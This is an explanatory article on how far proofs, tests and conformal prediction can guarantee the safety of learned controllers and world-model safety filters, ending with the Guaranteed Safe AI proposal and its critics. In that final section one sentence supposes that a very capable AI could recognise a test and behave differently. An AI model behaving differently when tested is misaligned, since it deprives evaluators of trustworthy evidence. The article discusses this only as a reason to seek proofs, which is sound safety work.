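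Eisele and colleagues tested whether the cart's models were accurate in the regions where they counted as certain. They compared five successive models with the simulator on two slices through the four-dimensional state space, using 81 × 81 states per slice and 32 inputs at each state. Wherever a model counted as certain, its one-step error was below 0.01, and the models were also accurate well beyond those regions. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate was cautious on that task, but the test did not cover states outside the two slices, errors that build up over many steps, or the walker.

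Unlike the barrier filter of Cheng and colleagues, Dyna-SAuR does not need to be given a safe set, but no theorem bounds its probability of failure on the plant. A proof would require bounding the model's error and verifying the filter network, and the verification would have to be repeated whenever the algorithm trains a new filter. The policy would not need a separate proof, since the filter has to be safe for any action the policy proposes.

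## What proofs and tests say about the real system

A proof covers a mathematical model of a machine, and people need the machine itself to be safe. To get from one to the other, an engineer has to argue roughly as follows:

1. In the model, the closed loop meets the requirement for every dynamics in the plausible-model set.
2. The real plant lies in that set and stays there.
3. The sensors report the state.
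4. The requirement captures what matters.
5. The code on the machine computes the policy that the proof covers, and does so on time.
6. Therefore the machine is safe.

A verifier can prove the statement about the model. The other premises are about the real system, and any of them can be false, even for the small plant. For that plant, the two-neuron policy provably keeps the state within 3.5 of the target for coefficients from 1.15 to 1.25 and disturbances up to 0.1.

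### From the model to the machine

The plant can leave the plausible-model set when it wears out or carries a new load. At a coefficient of 1.3, for example, even full correction cannot hold the state at 3.5. A larger set covers more such changes, but the guarantee still holds only for plants inside it. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) bounds how far a plant with a neural controller can stray from a trusted reference loop. The uncertainty class can include time delays and unmodelled dynamics, and Zenati and Aouf applied the method to models of a robot arm and of a lander descending through the Martian atmosphere. If an engineer allows for delays of up to 20 milliseconds and the real delay is 50, the bound no longer applies.

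Sensors can fail without any sign of trouble. Suppose the small plant's sensor freezes at 0.5 while the true state is 3. The policy keeps applying −0.5, and with a coefficient of 1.2 the state passes 3.5 after four steps.

A machine can also meet its written requirement and still cause an accident. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with one main wheel touching down well before the other. Its software blocked the spoilers and reverse thrust until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, a sensible rule to prevent their deployment in flight. The software followed the rule, but braking started too late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

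If the controller's computer misses its deadline, it may apply the previous input again. If that input was zero, the small plant goes from 3.5 to 4.2 in a single step, even though the network's weights are exactly the ones in the proof. Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed inputs that fooled image classifiers at points where a verifier had declared them robust, because the verifier's arithmetic differed slightly from the running network's.

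The doubts about the premises add up. If the proof has a δ of one in a million but the engineer gives each of the four premises about the world a 1% chance of being false, the argument supports a confidence of only about 96%. Reducing δ further would barely change this figure, so the engineer would do better to work on the sensors or the load.

### What failure-free trials can show

Testing the finished machine needs no model of the plant. Suppose each trial fails with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 0.05:

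p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes 4.74, and the engineer needs about 4,740 trials in total.

Regulators use a figure of 10^−9 per flight hour for catastrophic failures of large airliners. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years of operation for one aircraft or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand. Simulated hours are easier to accumulate, but they test the model, so they cannot resolve doubts about the model's accuracy.

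The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. In a deterministic closed loop, a thousand trials from the same starting state give no more information than one. Retraining the policy changes the system, so earlier trials no longer count unless the engineer can show that their results still apply. Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed. If two channels each fail once in a thousand trials and their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. However, two networks trained on the same data are unlikely to fail independently.

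### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one, without assuming a particular form for the dynamics. The engineer sets aside a calibration set of n transitions not used to train the model and gives each a score, such as the size of the model's prediction error. Let q be the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. The score on a new transition is then at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 calibration transitions and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score.

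The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. This is true if all 100 are independent draws from the same source. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds q only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%.

That 5% is an average over calibration sets as well as new transitions. For a particular set of 99 transitions, the true error rate is typically between 3% and 7%. The bound also applies to only one prediction at a time. To keep the total risk over a run of 20 steps to 5%, an engineer can allow 0.25% per step. At least 399 calibration transitions are then needed for q to be finite.

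Changing the policy can break exchangeability. Suppose the model of the small plant uses a coefficient of 1.15, the true coefficient is 1.2, and there is no disturbance. The prediction error at x is then 0.05|x|. If the calibration states are spread evenly within 2 of the target, q is about 0.095 for δ = 0.05. If a new policy keeps the state between 3 and 4, the error is between 0.15 and 0.2. The bound that should hold 95% of the time then fails at every step, even though the plant and the model have not changed. This is normal in reinforcement learning, because training is supposed to change which states the policy visits.

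### Planning from camera images

When a robot handles rope or pours rice, an engineer can't describe the state with a short list of variables. World models, like the one behind Dreamer, instead use a latent state, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from each camera image. Because nobody knows what these numbers mean, engineers can't use them to write a formula for a condition such as "the rope touches the obstacle". Researchers therefore usually train a classifier on images labelled as safe or unsafe.

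Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine such a model with conformal prediction. They calibrate an ellipsoid around each predicted latent state that should contain the true one. The planner optimises a path together with feedback corrections, computes a tube of possible states around the path, and constrains the whole tube to the region the classifier accepts. They also calibrate the classifier on images that break the requirement, so that such an image has only a small probability of passing. A further constraint keeps the tube close to the calibration data.

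Nath and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with 35 start and goal positions per task. An arm had to keep a joint angle within a limit, a gripper had to carry a cube without lifting it above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs that met the constraint.

| Planner | Joint angle | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With calibrated tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |
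| Same constraints, no tubes | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Learned reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and the rope. On the rope task, however, the planner reached its goal in 89% of runs with the tubes, compared with 100% without constraints. The learned filter probably scored low because of how it was trained for these tasks, since on the rope it did worse than no filter at all. By the calculation above, 35 runs without a violation are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 8%, and the cube's two violations are consistent with a rate of up to about 17%.

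Nath and colleagues prove that the latent state stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that prediction errors under the planner are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. They collected calibration data from varied starts and goals, which makes this assumption more plausible but does not establish it. The theorem also requires that the ellipsoids the planner computes at the planned states contain the ones at the states the robot actually reaches. On real arms, the researchers tested only the planner without safety constraints.

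### What the latent state leaves out

A safety policy that sees only images may be nearly as safe as one that receives the true state, if the images show everything that matters. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) compared the two in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Of 250 starting states from which an exact controller could guarantee safety, the image-based policy stayed safe from 240 and the state-based policy from 246.

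A safety filter can fail often when its camera cannot see the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes an experiment in which a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one with only a colour camera failed in 85% of trials.

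This was hard to foresee from standard accuracy figures. A simple classifier on the colour images labelled 87% of them correctly as safe or overheated, but most images were safe, so one could score well without recognising overheating. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the label the image removes. It was 22% for colour and 80% for infrared.

In another task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. A colour camera can show a spill, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only the colour camera predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once. Kim and colleagues found that using the extra sensors only during training can improve safety even if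 the robot later has just a colour camera, though the robot becomes more cautious.

An encoder can also discard a clearly visible hazard. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block, which appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed. A filter checked each proposed action and braked if the action looked hazardous. The researchers compared three sources for the filter's latent state: an ordinary world model, a world model trained with safety labels as an additional objective, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They used conformal prediction to limit each filter's probability of accepting a hazardous action to at most 2%.

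| Source of the latent state | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% bound to within sampling error, but the first, which used the ordinary world model, accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. Conformal prediction bounds the average over all hazards, and this filter offset its failure to detect the block by rejecting more of the hazards caused by the walls. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model gave both scenes the same decision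 in every pair, while the filter on the safety encoder distinguished them in 86% of pairs.

A better classifier cannot repair such a loss, because any filter that reads only the latent state must treat a safe and a hazardous situation alike when they share that state. Mootz and colleagues measure the loss by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded hazard must also block every safe action in the same cell as a hazard. Such a filter would block 96–97% of the safe actions with the ordinary world model and 44–46% with the safety encoder. These percentages depend on the size of the cells, but the safety encoder also did best with half as many cells and with twice as many.

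The last column of the table comes from a test with a planner. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the safety encoder, it reached just as many goals, and collisions fell to about 7%. The 2% bound does not apply to this result, because the calibration data came from random actions and a planner chooses its actions differently. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to planners for future work.

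### When the world model is confidently wrong

Several researchers have tried to detect a wrong world model during operation. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates sets of plausible latent transitions in advance, again assuming exchangeability. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) instead adjust the set while the robot is running.

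In one test by Cao and Bansal, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The models in an ensemble disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, so a filter that relied on their disagreement let the car crash. However, the difference between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the next image rose sharply. Cao and Bansal's filter allows for a similar error in the next prediction and acts on the worst case, so it steered the car away in time.

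They set the size of this margin with adaptive conformal inference. If α is the share of steps on which the error may exceed the margin, the algorithm updates a working value after every step:

α(t+1) = α(t) + λ(α − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. After a miss, the working value falls and the margin grows. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT), whatever produced the data. For the values used on the robot, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this is 17/T. After 1,000 steps, at most 21.7% are misses.

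This guarantee still holds when the policy changes, but it covers only a long-run average of prediction errors, so all the misses could occur just before a collision. The algorithm may also need an unlimited margin to achieve the guarantee, which would make the filter useless, so Cao and Bansal cap the margin using recorded runs. The capped version again assumes exchangeability, which they point out the filter itself can violate if the recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres. The combined theorem is weak with their settings on the real robot. For a run of 150 steps, or ten seconds, it guarantees with 75% probability that the error exceeds the margin on at most 56% of the steps.

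Cao and Bansal compared their safety filter with others in 480 hardware runs. A robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the filters had to prevent the throws that would miss. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. Cao and Bansal still write that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

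*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to improve a large model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. It adds a learned predictor of collisions and an adjustable penalty to keep the predicted cost within a budget. In simulation, the policy completed 64.5% of tasks overall and 53.25% without a collision, compared with 45% without a collision for the best competing method. When obstacles were in unfamiliar places, its lead shrank to 0.12 percentage points (49.62% against 49.50%). On a real robot, it completed 70% of tasks safely in a small number of trials.

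The researchers note that meeting the budget in the model does not establish that the policy meets the original constraint in use. In the first simulation, roughly one in six completed tasks involved a collision, although the predicted cost was about half the budget. The collision predictor was good by ordinary standards, and on test data it scored a randomly chosen collision higher than a randomly chosen safe step at least 91% of the time.

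*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites 163 works and sorts the evidence into four levels: the accuracy of the model, the quality of the plans, the behaviour of the machine, and its record over long operation. Good results at one level do not imply good results at the next. Wang and colleagues found few studies that trace an error from a prediction to its consequences, so it is often unclear which improvements in a model would prevent accidents.

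### How engineers justify learned controllers today

The best-documented deployments rely on a limited operating range and conventional protection around the network. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues used a neural policy to shape the plasma in TCV, a research fusion device in Lausanne. The network, trained entirely in a physics simulator, read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

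The researchers varied uncertain physical parameters during training and ended simulated runs that came near operating limits or entered regions where the simulator was unreliable. In the experiments, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The network then held several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. The paper supports the controller with a good simulator and successful experiments, but does not prove stability. Losing the plasma on this machine usually ruins only one short experiment. The same evidence would not be enough for a power plant, where such a loss could damage the reactor wall.

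Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used learning in the safeguard itself. They trained a network to approximate the set of states from which a car can no longer avoid leaving its lane, given the shape of the road, the friction and the size of the disturbance. They then tested it as a filter on a full-scale car close to the limit of its tyres, with accelerations of up to about 0.99 g. The car stayed within the lateral limits in every session, both with a driver trying to leave them and with an autonomous racing controller. These tests are strong practical evidence that such a filter can work near a car's limits, but they don't provide a failure rate for public roads.

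Aviation authorities are more cautious. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. The paper assumes that developers freeze the model before approval, and it leaves reinforcement learning and learning during operation for later. The applicant has to define the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor the system in service. In late 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications based on this work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also separates systems that have finished learning from systems that continue to learn in use.

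Under such rules, a frozen network behind a conventional safety filter has a much clearer route to approval than a policy that keeps updating itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending this kind of argument from controllers to AI systems in general. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model or a bound on the probability that it violates the specification there. They expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs. People would not have to trust the AI that found a proof, because a simple program can check each step.

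Proofs are attractive because they cover all inputs in their scope, while tests cannot cover everything a very capable system might do, particularly if it could recognise a test and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to be inexact. It can include a range of hypotheses, much as robust control covers a set of plants, and the proof then has to hold for all of them.

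In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that a proof about a physical system is only as good as the model of that system and the data about its initial state. Proving that a new molecule will not harm people, for instance, would require a model of human biology far more detailed than any that exists. He expects strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats to remain out of reach in the near term, even with help from AI.

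This objection is hard to answer for an AI system that talks to people or does research, because its world model would have to predict how people respond. Considering a wider range of hypotheses makes it more likely that one of them is true, but also that no useful action can be proved safe. The objection is weaker when the specification concerns only software. A proof that a program never reads memory outside its allotted range depends on a model of the processor, which engineers designed and documented. Power grids and factories fall between these extremes, with known equations and limited ways to fail.

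The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Its plans include tools for writing world models and specifications, and applications in areas such as electricity grids. The method of Nath and colleagues already has all three parts of the framework: a learned world model, a learned specification and a probabilistic guarantee. Its task involved only one gripper, one cube and a height limit, and two of its 35 runs still broke the limit.
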